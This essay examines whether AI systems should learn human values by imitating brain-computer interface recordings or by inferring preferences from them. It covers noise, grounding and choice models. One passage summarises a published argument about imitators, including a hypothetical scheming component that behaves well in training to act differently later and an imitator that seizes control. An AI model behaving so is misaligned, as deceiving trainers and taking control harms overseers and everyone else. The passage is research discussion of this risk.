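# Learning human values from brain-computer interface signals: imitation versus inferred preferences

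## Where the question comes from and what it means

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and passes it to a computer. A person with paralysis can use one to steer a cursor or a prosthetic arm, and *On using AI for EEG-based BCI applications* (2025), a review of the field, puts people with disabilities first among those who stand to benefit. Some AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions, see another possible use for BCIs. Most of the evidence about those values that AI systems receive today is text, ratings and choices, and recording people's brain activity while they read, judge or choose might add to it.

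Developers could use such a recording in two ways. *Neural imitation* means training a model to reproduce the recorded responses, alone or together with the person's behaviour, without assigning them a meaning. *Preference inference* means estimating what the person wants, using the recording as noisy evidence alongside their choices and ratings. Nobody appears to have tested the two against each other on human values, so anyone choosing between them has to rely on research done for other purposes.

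### What a BCI records

Today's methods for reading brain activity detect either the electrical signals of neurons or the extra oxygenated blood that active brain tissue draws. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that the same currents produce. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygenation inside a scanner, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) takes similar measurements using light that passes through the skull. Surgeons can also lay electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or insert fine ones into the tissue. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain, but learning about values requires only reading its activity.

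Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, suggested judging these methods by how invasive they are, how fine-grained their data is, and how much of the brain they record from, which he called "scale". A commenter preferred "coverage", because a laboratory could record 100,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre and still miss nearly all of the brain.

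The ratings in the table come from *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper. The figures for fMRI and implanted electrodes come from *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the write-up of a meeting of neurotechnology and AI researchers, and from a comment on the write-up.

| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time | Coverage | Invasive? |
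|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Low | High | Cortex | No |
| fNIRS | Low to medium | Medium | Superficial cortex | No |
| MEG | Medium | High | Mainly cortex | No |
| fMRI | High (about 1 mm) | Low (about 1 second) | Whole brain | No |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface (ECoG) | Very high | High | A local patch of cortex | Yes |
| Implanted electrodes | Single neurons | High | Hundreds to thousands of contacts, roughly one neuron each | Yes, inside the tissue |

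Donoso's top mark for surface electrodes seems too high. A commenter on Long's post put their spatial resolution at a few millimetres at best, which is coarser than fMRI, though they clearly give a cleaner and better localised signal than scalp recordings. Only implanted electrodes record individual neurons, and they destroy some of the tissue they enter.

Values are awkward to study with brain recordings because some of the relevant regions lie deep below the cortex. The regions that Donoso lists for valuation include two of these, the ventral striatum and the amygdala. An annotator could wear an EEG or fNIRS headset through a working day, but those headsets record mainly from the cortex. An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain, but the annotator has to lie still inside it. Long thought that alignment research might get by with non-invasive equipment, but added that he was "not at all clear"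 on how much resolution it would need.

### Imitation, feedback, inference and grounding

*Imitation learning* trains a model to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. A language model does this when it learns to predict the next word of human text. The training neither includes nor requires an explanation of why the writer chose that word.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the usual way of fitting a chatbot to human preferences. People compare or score a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to these ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Donoso objects that ratings are observable actions and capture only part of the process by which a person reaches a judgement.

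*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary training, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. But the same behaviour can have several explanations. A man who walks the long way to work every morning may like the park, dislike the hill on the short route, or not know that the short route exists, and his walking fits all three equally well. People who propose using brain recordings to learn values hope the recordings will provide extra evidence to help separate such explanations.

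*Grounding* means establishing what a neural signal stands for, usually by matching it to known stimuli, choices or reports. An experimenter might show a volunteer fifty plainly wrong answers and fifty right ones, and look for a pattern that appears with the wrong ones. The resulting model, called a *decoder*, turns a recording into a label or number, such as "approves" or "error noticed". Grounding is hard because a single brain region can have several functions. Donoso describes the insula as involved in sensing the state of the body and in a variety of feelings, so a stronger signal from it could accompany any of these.

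### Long's three proposals and a comment beneath them

Before Long's post, *WBE and DRL*, an essay on gwern.net, had sketched "brain imitation learning", in which a model learns from many people's brains without being a copy of any one. Long, who works on AI consciousness and related issues, set out the options in the form that later discussion adopted. He credited most of them to conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher.

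Long's post focused on how brain data could aid existing alignment techniques. He left out the popular ideas that BCIs might make people smarter or "merge" them with AI systems, as Elon Musk and Sam Altman have urged, though he thought both deserved further study. He thought brain data could help through both its quantity and its quality. Someone answering questions at a computer for 30 minutes would produce far more data with a BCI attached. A model trained on that data might also learn to think about a sentence as a person does, while a model trained only on text might produce the same sentence using inhuman concepts. Hubinger asked how much of the additional data would be meaningful once the noise was removed, and Long left the question open.

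The post then attached brain data to three techniques.

In imitative amplification, a person works with help from an AI model, and the next model learns to imitate that assisted person. Long proposed that the model imitate the person's language plus some part of the BCI's output. He thought imitating all of the output might be too difficult and unnecessary. He also gave a variant in which the model receives the BCI output as information but imitates only the language. Hubinger called the variant "a little bit tricky" because machine learning is not usually set up that way.

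Another proposal was that brain recordings could give AI systems more information about how a human judge reacts. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, and in approval-based amplification, a person rates what a model does. Both methods give the model little feedback, sometimes only a yes or no. Long recognized that somebody would first have to ground the brain signals in actual sentiments, and he doubted that the result would beat asking people to rate things from 1 to 10. A commenter partly answered this doubt by pointing out that brains register many reactions at once, while few people can introspect along fifteen axes simultaneously. A BCI might therefore show that a reply scores 4 out of 10 on approval, 6 on cringiness and 7 on funny. The commenter conceded that the relevant regions are rather deep in the brain. When Long asked how to ground such readings, and suggested calibrating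 on one feeling after another, the reply was that this sounded about right.

The last proposal was value learning, the use people most often suggest in conversation. Many different value functions could produce the same words and behaviour, and information about the brain might narrow the set. Long said the least about this proposal. He wrote that developing it would require detailed ideas about how the brain represents value. He thought the extra information might help even if no one could "read" values off the brain directly.

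The contrast between neural imitation and preference inference comes from a short comment on the post. The commenter agreed with the rest of the post but suggested that grounding might matter only for value learning. For human imitation, "just the raw signals might be enough". The alternative was to extract "some representation of inconsistent proto-preferences" from the recordings and then find a way to reconcile them, but the commenter thought this could depend on knowing far more about how the brain works. A *proto-preference* is a partial preference, possibly in conflict with others, before any attempt to combine them. *Consistent preferences* contain no cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, so the options can be ranked or assigned utilities.

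The remark is three hedged sentences with no supporting argument, but it identifies the difficulty well. Extracting preferences requires a theory of the brain, and reconciling them requires a theory of what a person with conflicting wishes really wants. Imitation appears to need neither theory. Long's approval proposal falls between imitation and preference inference, since it needs a decoder but not a ranking free of cycles. I class it as a modest form of preference inference because its purpose is to find out what the judge thinks.

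In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post from the same year, niplav did not think learning values from BCI signals was worthwhile. The post considered putting people with BCIs inside an AI system's reward function. The system would present outcomes, the person would signal how desirable each one is, and the system would look for ways to reach the best-rated ones. If the brain held a utility function in some identifiable place, developers could use it directly. niplav thought this unlikely because brains probably do not keep what a person ultimately wants separate from the plans and habits that serve it. This is a problem for preference inference in particular. niplav also had doubts about imitation, expecting a human imitation to be much less trustworthy in unfamiliar situations than a full emulation of a human brain.

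A respondent to *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a broader objection. The respondent, who pointed readers to Long for the opposite view, denied that AI systems will struggle to understand human values. In the respondent's view, the hard part of alignment is getting an AI system to pursue any goal its makers choose. If that is right, even a perfect method for learning values from brains would leave most of the problem unsolved. The choice between methods would still matter, because the makers would still have to give the system a goal.

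### The same division in 2023 and 2026

In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and domain specialists met for two hours to map what neurotechnology could do for alignment. They sorted their ideas into six clusters, and the write-up lists two that resemble the pair in the comment: "BCIs to extract human knowledge" and "BCIs creating a reward signal". (The others were enhancing humans, understanding how people form values, combining human and AI thinking under the name "cyborgism", and emulating whole brains.)

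The case for extraction starts from the fact that developers already train AI systems to imitate human outputs. Those outputs are only by-products of thought, so recording brain activity could get closer to the source. The reward-signal proposals instead use brain activity as a measure of how good or bad something is for people or seems to them. In one version, very large numbers of people wear BCIs that measure their well-being. In another, an AI system tests people's reactions to hypothetical actions and learns from them as it goes.

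The match with imitation and inference is loose, however. One idea in the extraction cluster was to label a large body of recordings with the values they express, which amounts to grounding. Another was to use machine learning to discover latent "value spaces" in unlabelled recordings, which is not plain copying because the aim is still to find values. The idea closest to using signals without interpreting them appeared under cyborgism. It was to train a model to go directly from brain recordings to behaviour, and then steer it with recordings of people thinking about good things.

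Participants also ranked the clusters. They judged the approaches with the greatest potential impact on alignment to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, judged hard to build but not especially valuable. These rankings are weak evidence. The sixteen participants had two hours for everything, including brainstorming. They divided themselves into groups that each ranked the clusters on one variable, so each ranking reflects the opinion of only some of the sixteen. No one joined the group on cost, so the organisers filled in that ranking themselves. The definition of "feasibility" also assumed that good enough hardware already existed, and the definition of "impact" assumed that the approach had succeeded. A trend across six clusters also doesn't settle whether extraction or a reward signal is more promising.

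Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, arrived at a similar division by sorting published experiments. He writes *B*(*t*) for a person's brain activity over time, *A*(*t*) for their observable actions, and *B*\*(*t*) for whatever a recording captures of *B*(*t*). Actions originate in the brain, so *A*(*t*) is a projection of *B*(*t*), and he hypothesizes that *B*\*(*t*) contains some things that *A*(*t*) leaves out. Neural imitation and preference inference both depend on this hypothesis. If a recording held nothing about a person's values beyond what their behaviour shows, the only reason to make one would be that it cost less than observing behaviour.

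He finds two styles of work. In *pattern decoding*, researchers align a model with the brain's representations, usually in visual, auditory or language regions. In *cognitive and computational inference*, they identify a signal that reflects a particular mental process, such as noticing an error, and use it to train a reinforcement learning model. The names can be confusing because pattern decoding is the style closer to neural imitation, even though a decoder, meaning a model that labels recordings, is a tool for inference.

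Donoso places valuation on the inference side and rates the amount of existing research there as low. His inference yields a reward or error signal but, unlike the commenter's, does not go on to reconcile conflicting preferences. His main proposal is to add a valuation signal to the reward used in RLHF. He also suggests training the reward model to predict neural signals alongside ratings, which would combine the two styles by using neural imitation within a system for inferring preferences.

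### One recording, followed through both approaches

Suppose a woman wearing an EEG headset asks an AI system about her poem and reads two replies. Reply A is an accurate, blunt list of faults. Reply B is warm and contains one false statement about the poem. Her recording shows a brief deflection when she reaches the false statement, and she then picks B.

Ordinary RLHF would keep only the choice. The reward model learns to score B above A, and because its data has no record of the false statement, it may learn that people prefer warm falsehoods.

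Neural imitation would keep the whole recording. The model learns to predict both the EEG trace and her choice from the two replies. After enough sessions, it can predict that a sentence of this kind will produce a deflection of this shape, and that she will choose the warm reply anyway. Nobody has to say what the deflection is, so the training doesn't treat it as more important than the traces of her blinking or boredom, which the model also learns to reproduce as far as they are predictable.

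Preference inference starts with a calibration session, before she reads either reply. She sees statements already known to be true or false, and the experimenters fit a decoder to her responses. When the deflection later appears, the decoder labels it "error noticed", with some probability of being wrong. This label conflicts with the evidence from her choice. The system might conclude that she dislikes errors but likes warmth more, in which case a warm and accurate reply would suit her better than either A or B. Her choice alone could not have shown this. But if the decoder has mistaken surprise at an odd word for noticing an error, the system will wrongly infer from the signal that she was concerned about accuracy.

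The experiment is plausible. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, proposed inferring preferences from the EEG of annotators who read without stating a choice.

Suppose she repeats the exercise for a week, and picks the blunt reply in the mornings and the warm one at night. A model trained by imitation can reproduce both habits without reconciling them. A system that infers consistent preferences has to resolve the conflict by treating one habit as noise, letting the preference depend on the hour, or giving one of the two more weight, and her recordings do not determine which. Imitation postpones the decision. Given a new reply, the model predicts a trace and a choice, but if its developers want to use the trace to improve the reply, they have to decide whether a deflection counts for or against it.

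## The argument for copying neural responses without interpreting them

The commenter who suggested copying raw signals did not say how to train a model on them, but research on brain data in machine learning offers a simple recipe. Developers take the loss that a model already minimises, meaning the number that measures how wrong its outputs are, and add a second loss for failing to match the recording:

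L = L(behaviour) + λ·L(neural)

L(behaviour) might measure how badly the model predicts a person's next word or choice. L(neural) measures how badly it matches that person's brain activity. The developers choose λ, which sets how much neural errors count relative to behavioural ones. They can use the formula without knowing what any neural signal means.

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, trained image classifiers with almost exactly this objective, using recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The neural loss rose when two pictures evoked similar activity in the mice but the network's internal features for them differed, so the network did not have to output the recordings themselves. *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) had already proposed training a network to reproduce the distances between brain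 responses to different stimuli. Neither copying these similarities nor predicting the recordings directly requires interpreting the signals.

Choosing λ is hard. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, warned that an extra loss can start to hurt the main task, and that it isn't always easy to tell when. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, found the same danger in a simplified mathematical model where brain and task are both linear. A large fixed λ reduced errors when task data was scarce, but with more data the model did worse than one trained on the task alone. Developers can avoid this by testing several values of λ and keeping the one that scores best, but there is no agreed score for human values. They would probably tune λ on how well the model predicts words or choices, and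 the best setting for that may not be the best for capturing what people care about.

### Predicting the recording or receiving it

The formula describes the first of Long's two versions, in which the model predicts both the words and some of the recording. In the second, the model receives the recording and predicts only the words, so there is no L(neural) term.

In the second version, a chatbot answering a stranger would lack an input it relied on throughout training, because it has no recording of anyone's brain. Hubinger's remark about machine learning set-ups only hints at this problem. A model could also learn to read answers from the recordings without learning the reasons for them. If a woman is about to type "yes", for example, activity in the brain areas that control her fingers may already show it.

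The first version avoids both problems, since developers can discard the neural output after training and keep what the rest of the network learned from it. Lewis and colleagues assume this arrangement, with recordings available only in training. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of what neuroscience could do for AI safety, suggests a way to combine the two versions. A language model would first generate "hidden brain tokens", a prediction of the brain activity, and then write text conditioned on that prediction. Using the model would not require a headset.

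### Gwern's case for brains as side data

The fullest case for learning from brains in this way is *WBE and DRL* (whole-brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning). Its author, Gwern, suggests that an ordinary neural network could learn from its usual data while recordings from human brains serve as extra data to guide it. Gwern credits the idea to a Reddit commentator called starspawn0, and thinks it shows that artificial brains need not be built in either of the two ways people usually imagine, which are learning everything from scratch and scanning one brain to reproduce it in full.

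The essay's simplest example uses eye movements. A network trained to look where human drivers look does not have to learn separately which parts of the road matter. Similarly, EEG recorded from listeners could be supplied alongside a piece of music as a description of it.

The essay's summary describes imitating "an average brain", but its main text proposes learning the general algorithm that each brain runs in a slightly different form. In the procedure Gwern sketches, researchers would show a set of images to many people and record their brains. They would train a "seed" network to match one person's recordings, adjust the seed to reduce the error, and repeat with the next person. The procedure is modeled on MAML, a method for finding starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly to a new task.

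The distinction matters for values because averaging can hide disagreement. If half the volunteers like a joke and half are repelled by it, their average response may be a mild one that none of them had. A seed network that adapts to each person would preserve the disagreement, but its developers would have to choose whose brain it adapts to.

Gwern acknowledges that the early results were not the best available on any task, and suspects that a more straightforward method with far more data usually wins. Gwern finds it interesting that EEG improves music or image classification at all. A bibliography on the same site, the *'brain imitation learning' directory*, includes work up to 2026. Judging by their titles, most entries concern vision, language or gaze, and only a few concern what people like or want.

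The essay makes one suggestion about values, which is that developers could use brain activations as a reward where explicit labels are hard to obtain, as with moral judgements or feelings of fairness. But someone must first decide which activations are good, and that decision turns the method into preference inference.

### Copying still involves choices about what matters

The main attraction of neural imitation is that the training step needs no theory of value. This is less true of the preparation, because developers must choose which brain regions and time windows to copy and how to measure the mismatch between the model's output and the recorded responses. Each choice gives some signals more weight than others.

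Squared error makes such a choice automatically. It penalises large misses most, so a strong response to the brightness of the screen will dominate a faint one to an insult unless somebody rescales them. Li and colleagues did this by weighting each neuron by how consistently it responded to repeats of the same picture. They also fed pupil size, eye position and running speed into the network that cleaned up their recordings, to account for what they called irrelevant eye and body movements. This is sensible in a study of mouse vision, but it might remove part of the evidence in a study of values. Long's post lists pupil dilation among the other sources of information about people.

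A second claimed advantage is that copying loses nothing to a wrong interpretation. A decoder that outputs "error noticed" discards the rest of the recording, and if the label is wrong, the mistake carries through to everything built on it. Neural imitation keeps more of the recording, but the theory in Lewis and colleagues points to a different kind of loss. They study a two-stage method in which the model first learns which input features predict the recording, then learns the task with a penalty for using any other features. With plenty of recordings and task data, the recording helps only because the model learns to ignore inputs that the recorded activity does not respond to.

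That is useful if the recording covers everything relevant. But suppose an EEG headset records a man's cortical response to the wording of an offer and misses a deeper brain structure's response to whether the seller has kept past promises. The penalty would then discourage the model from using promise-keeping to predict his choices. Enough data on his choices would correct this, but the penalty has the most influence when such data is scarce, which is also when brain data is supposed to help most. The result comes from a linear model with one training method, so it may not carry over to large networks. Still, it shows how a developer who never interprets a signal can end up treating whatever the device missed as unimportant.

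### What a model learns from a noisy recording

Brain recordings are noisy, and whether this is fatal to copying depends on the kind of noise. Write the recorded response to a sentence x as

r = s(x) + a(x) + ε

Here s(x) is the brain's typical response to the sentence x, a(x) is the typical contribution from outside the brain, such as blinks and muscle activity, and ε is everything that varies independently of the sentence and averages to zero. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean recorded response to x, which is s(x) + a(x). With enough data, a model will therefore learn to leave ε out, even though every recording it was trained on contained some.

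The model will also learn a(x), the artefacts that depend on the text. If readers tend to blink at the end of a long sentence or clench their jaws at a rude one, the model will predict the electrical trace of the blink or clench along with the brain's response, and more data will make it better at doing so. Some artefacts are useful, since a clenched jaw may well be evidence of what the reader thinks, but a camera could record the jaw for much less money.

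The independent noise also limits the measured accuracy of any prediction. Researchers often report R², the share of a recording's variance that a model accounts for. If the stimulus drives 20% of the variance and noise makes up the rest, a perfect predictor would reach R² = 0.20, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.20, or about 0.45, between prediction and recording. This maximum is called the *noise ceiling*. For single viewings of an image in visual fMRI, Lewis and colleagues cite noise ceilings of roughly 20% to 60% of the variance, which correspond to maximum correlations of about 0.45 to 0.77. Reactions to a moral argument may well be less predictable than reactions to a photograph.

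A model that scores 0.20 against a ceiling of 0.20 has learned everything predictable in the recording, but one that scores slightly less may have missed the part that matters. If 14 of the 20 percentage points reflect how the sentence looks and sounds, 5 come from blinks and muscles, and 1 reflects how much the reader approves, a model that ignored approval would still reach 0.19, or 95% of the ceiling. A preference-inference system would face the same weak signal, but its developers would be looking for it and could test whether their decoder had found it.

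Averaging ten responses to the same stimulus cuts the variance of the independent noise to a tenth, which raises the ceiling in the example above from 0.20 to 20/28, or about 0.71. Repetition works well for photographs but less well for reactions like surprise or indignation, because a reader who sees a false statement for the tenth time already knows it is false.

The mouse experiment shows how much noise can matter in practice. Li and colleagues showed their mice 5,100 images, but only 100 of them more than once. Similarities between images computed from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeats. They then trained a separate network to predict each neuron's response and used its predictions in place of the recordings, which raised the correlation to 0.73. Classifiers trained on these cleaned-up similarities coped much better with corrupted images, while those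 trained on the raw similarities did not get the same boost. The reassuring result about averages applies to squared error on the responses themselves, but Li and colleagues matched similarities between responses scaled to unit length. Noise pulls such similarities towards zero, and more data of the same kind does not correct this. So relying on "just the raw signals" may be too optimistic even where interpretation is unnecessary.

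Calling ε noise is also a problem because it can include real changes in what a person prefers. The woman in the earlier example preferred blunt replies in the morning and warm ones at night. If the model's inputs don't include the time of day, this change is treated as variation unrelated to the text, and training with squared error makes the model predict an average of her morning and nighttime responses.

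### Does predicting a brain make a model think like one?

Mineault and colleagues give the best argument for Long's hope that brain data would lead models to think about sentences as people do. A model can copy human behaviour by finding a shortcut that works on the training examples, and then fail catastrophically on different ones. They compare brain data to *process supervision*, in which developers reward a model for its intermediate steps as well as its answer. Process supervision has improved mathematical reasoning in language models, but good examples of intermediate steps are tedious and expensive to collect. A brain recording reflects how a person reached a judgement, including steps the person could not have described.

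One weakness in the analogy is that a written proof shows its steps in a form that a model can use, whereas a neural recording shows only traces of them. Different computations can predict the same traces, so a model could predict them without reproducing the brain's steps, just as a harbour's tide table predicts the height of the water without representing the Moon.

Lewis and colleagues state a precise version of this for their linear model. Let A be the map from inputs to hidden brain features, and H the map from those features to the recording. For any invertible matrix G, replacing A with AG and H with G⁻¹H leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose a person's brain has one feature for "false" and another for "unkind". A model could instead use their sum and their difference, and it would predict the recording exactly as well. The data fixes the space that the features span, but not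 the features themselves. For some uses the space is enough, since anything computed linearly from "false" and "unkind" can also be computed from the sum and the difference. But a developer could not open up the model and expect to find the person's concepts there. (Rewards inferred from behaviour have an ambiguity of their own, which belongs to the theory of preference inference.)

A large network can get around the neural loss in a cruder way, by predicting the recording in one part and the person's words in another, with little information passing between the two. Both losses would fall, but the brain data would not influence the network's words. Matching features that the network also uses for its main task, as Li and colleagues did, makes this harder. The hidden brain tokens also make it harder, because the text has to depend on them.

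Better performance does not settle the question either. Lewis and colleagues predict that even brain data unrelated to the task can help slightly, because any extra constraint discourages a model from fitting noise in its training data. The mouse study partly supports this. When Li and colleagues shuffled the similarities so that they no longer matched the images, their classifiers still became somewhat more robust to corrupted images. Correctly matched data helped considerably more, with accuracy of about 50% at the highest noise level, compared with about 20% for a network with no neural loss. The brain data therefore contributed something specific, at least about vision in mice. Speech models trained on brain recordings of human listeners have also improved on some tasks that involve meaning, but that is still some way from learning human values.

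### General objections to imitation

A system trained with an added neural loss still learns to reproduce what people do, so the older objections to imitation apply.

*Against mimicry*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is that it should never do anything the user wouldn't do, which seems to rule out most catastrophes. Problems arise when the machine cannot copy the person exactly. In Christiano's example, a man teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can knock the blocks over just as he does, but it takes 10 seconds to stack them.

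If the robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, it never matches the man, because he never takes that long. If it always knocks them over, it matches him 5% of the time. So by this measure, the best imitation is to fail every time. Christiano notes that other natural measures give the same answer, including the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The man wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and succeed, but he has never demonstrated that.

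Copying the man's neural responses would not solve this. His brain presumably reacts when the pile collapses, but a model that copies the reaction without interpreting it learns only that collapses go with a certain pattern of activity. Nothing in that association makes the model avoid collapses. For that, someone has to establish that the pattern means something went wrong. Christiano's own response was to give up pure copying and fall back on maximisation, either by inferring what the person is trying to achieve (he mentions IRL) or by having a rater score the imitation.

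He later offered a partial remedy in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person performs the task in a way that the machine can imitate, while a second AI system tries to tell their performances apart. The man, for example, would learn to stack his blocks slowly. The method only works for tasks that both can do in the same way, so if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, it can't produce any movement. It also transfers badly to brain recordings, because people can't deliberately make their brain's response to an insult easier to imitate, the way they can slow down their hands.

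Researchers can adapt to the models in the person's place by recording whatever responses the models already predict well. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this tendency in ordinary imitation learning, where researchers concentrate on tasks that available systems can do. In brain recording, it would favour responses to sights and sounds over responses to what people care about.

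Another objection is that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce its faults along with its strengths. Mineault and colleagues accept this, and mention favouritism towards one's own group and judgement that others can manipulate. They propose copying selectively, keeping strengths such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That is reasonable advice, but it requires knowing which signals carry the strengths and which carry the faults, and neural imitation was attractive because it didn't require such knowledge.

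Brain data could even make the problem worse. A manager may feel a flash of prejudice towards a job applicant, recognise it and treat the applicant fairly. A model trained on her behaviour learns only from the fair treatment, while one trained on her brain activity also learns to reproduce the prejudice, and nothing in its training marks that reaction as one she rejected.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations and beyond human ability

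Most of the worry about imitation concerns situations unlike those in the training data. niplav gave no argument for trusting imitations less than whole-brain emulations in such situations, but there is a simple one. An accurate emulation reproduces the mechanism behind a person's responses, so it does what that mechanism would do in a new situation. An imitation only matches the person's recorded responses, so its behaviour in new situations depends on how the network generalises.

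A neural loss should make an imitation more like an emulation, because it constrains more of what happens between input and output, but how much more is unknown. In the theory of Lewis and colleagues, brain data usually becomes more valuable when the test inputs vary more along directions that don't affect the recorded activity. The exception is certain adversarial inputs, on which the model does worse than if it had never seen the brain data. Gwern would add that the comparison with emulation may have little practical importance, since scanning and running a whole brain is so demanding that a network that only imitates one could arrive long before.

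Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitators against the most serious objection, that an advanced one would cause human extinction. Their main argument is that an imitator that seized control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a human, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few who did would accept extinction. Training, however, pushes imitators to be hard to tell apart from the humans they copy.

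Cohen and Hutter then answer six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals. In one, a scheming component imitates people perfectly during training so that it can act differently later. They reply that some other part of the network must be doing the actual imitation, and that the schemer only approves the result during training. A component that always approved would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the schemer. They admit that this reply is weaker for some network designs, such as those that use the same weights for several purposes.

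Their case should extend to neural imitation, since predicting a recording is supervised learning just as predicting a word is. It would not cover a system that pursues decoded approval as a long-term goal, and they regard long-term planning agents as the real danger. This favours copying regardless of how well it captures values. But the argument assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well, and niplav doubts this in unfamiliar situations, while Christiano doubts it in general. A model could also easily avoid causing extinction even if its representation of what people want were badly distorted.

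The remaining objection is that an imitator can do no more than the person it copies. Christiano replies that it could imitate a person who already has help from an AI system, which is the idea behind imitative amplification in Long's post. A brain recording of the assisted person would fit into this scheme without much change. The limit on skill also matters less for learning values, because a system that learns how a person reacts to a broken promise doesn't need to outperform her. Imitation is harder when there is no reaction to record. If an AI system drafts a 10,000-page plan for a city's water supply, a resident can react to a summary, but the recording will contain her response to the summary rather than to the full plan.

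## The theory of inferring preferences from brain data

A system that knows why people chose something can predict what they would choose in conditions they have never faced, while an imitator has little basis for such predictions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past sales offer little guidance on what Danes would do if it fell. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used them to simulate their choices at other rates. An imitator trained on the same purchases would have learned only how people buy cars under the high tax.

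To infer preferences from choices, the economists had to assume something about how preferences produce choices. The hope is that brain recordings could replace part of that assumption with evidence.

### The noisy-choice model

The standard assumption is that people tend to choose what they prefer, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. For a choice between A and B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δu))

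Here Δu is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and β measures how reliably the person's choices follow that difference. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and when β is large they pick the better one almost every time. Economists call this a logit model, and machine-learning researchers call people who fit it *Boltzmann-rational*. Reward models in RLHF usually use the same formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers normally treat β as one fixed number covering all the noise in people's feedback.

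Suppose a man picks A over B 70% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives β·Δu = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β = 1, then Δu is about 0.85, so he prefers A but sometimes picks B by mistake. An imitator would also pick A 70% of the time. A system that inferred his preference and maximised it would always pick A, which would serve him better than his own choices do.

But β = −1 and Δu = −0.85 give exactly the same behaviour. In that case he prefers B but tends to pick A. The imitator, like the man, is wrong 70% of the time, while the maximiser, which always picks A, is wrong every time. Measured against the best option, the imitator loses an average of 0.25 units of utility per choice if β is positive and 0.59 if it is negative. The maximiser loses nothing if β is positive and 0.85 if it is negative, so its performance depends more on the assumption that β is positive.

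Getting the sign right may still not be enough, because the other 30% of his choices may not be slips. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often attribute apparent randomness to something the person can see and the observer can't. A man who takes an umbrella on 70% of mornings may be choosing perfectly each time after looking at the sky. Handing him an umbrella every morning, or on a random 70% of mornings, would be a mistake. A brain recording might help by showing that he had noticed the clouds.

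People also have habits that have nothing to do with the merits of the options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds a term for these habits, η, so the log-odds of choosing A are η + β·Δu. This default term includes effects such as the order in which the options appear. All five explanations in this table produce log-odds of 0.85, or a 70% chance of choosing A.

| Explanation | η | β | Δu | Better option |
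|---|---|---|---|---|
| He mildly prefers A | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | A |
| He strongly prefers A but pays little attention | 0 | 0.2 | 4.24 | A |
| He doesn't care, and tends to click on the left, where A is | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| He prefers B, but tends to click on the left | 1.85 | 1 | −1 | B |
| He prefers B, and tends to choose what he likes less | 0 | −1 | −0.85 | B |

The last row is far-fetched, since few people reliably choose what they like less. The fourth row is quite ordinary, though, and a maximiser that did not account for it would be just as wrong.

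Xing lets β vary from question to question, since some differences take more effort to notice than others. He proves that choices alone, however many, cannot in general separate reward, attention and defaults. An even split between two options can mean that they are equally good or that the difference is hard to see. For example, if half of all readers pick the reply with a false statement about a poem, they may not mind the falsehood, or they may have missed it. Lower attention also increases the number of choices needed to tell which option is better. That number is proportional to 1/(β²·Δu²), so halving attention quadruples it.

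Other measurements can help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not, and that gaze behaved like a default. These results are encouraging for brain recordings, although they required only timing and eye tracking. Also, if a reader doesn't notice the false statement, her brain may not register it as false.

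### What a wrong model of choice costs

An error in the assumed link between preferences and choices can make the inferred preferences very inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models of this link before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

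*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with simulated people. In one example, a person moves around a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. They plan at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and go there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much better. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm to the inference than the irrationality itself. When the observer knew the kind of irrationality, some irrational behaviour even made the person's reward easier to infer.

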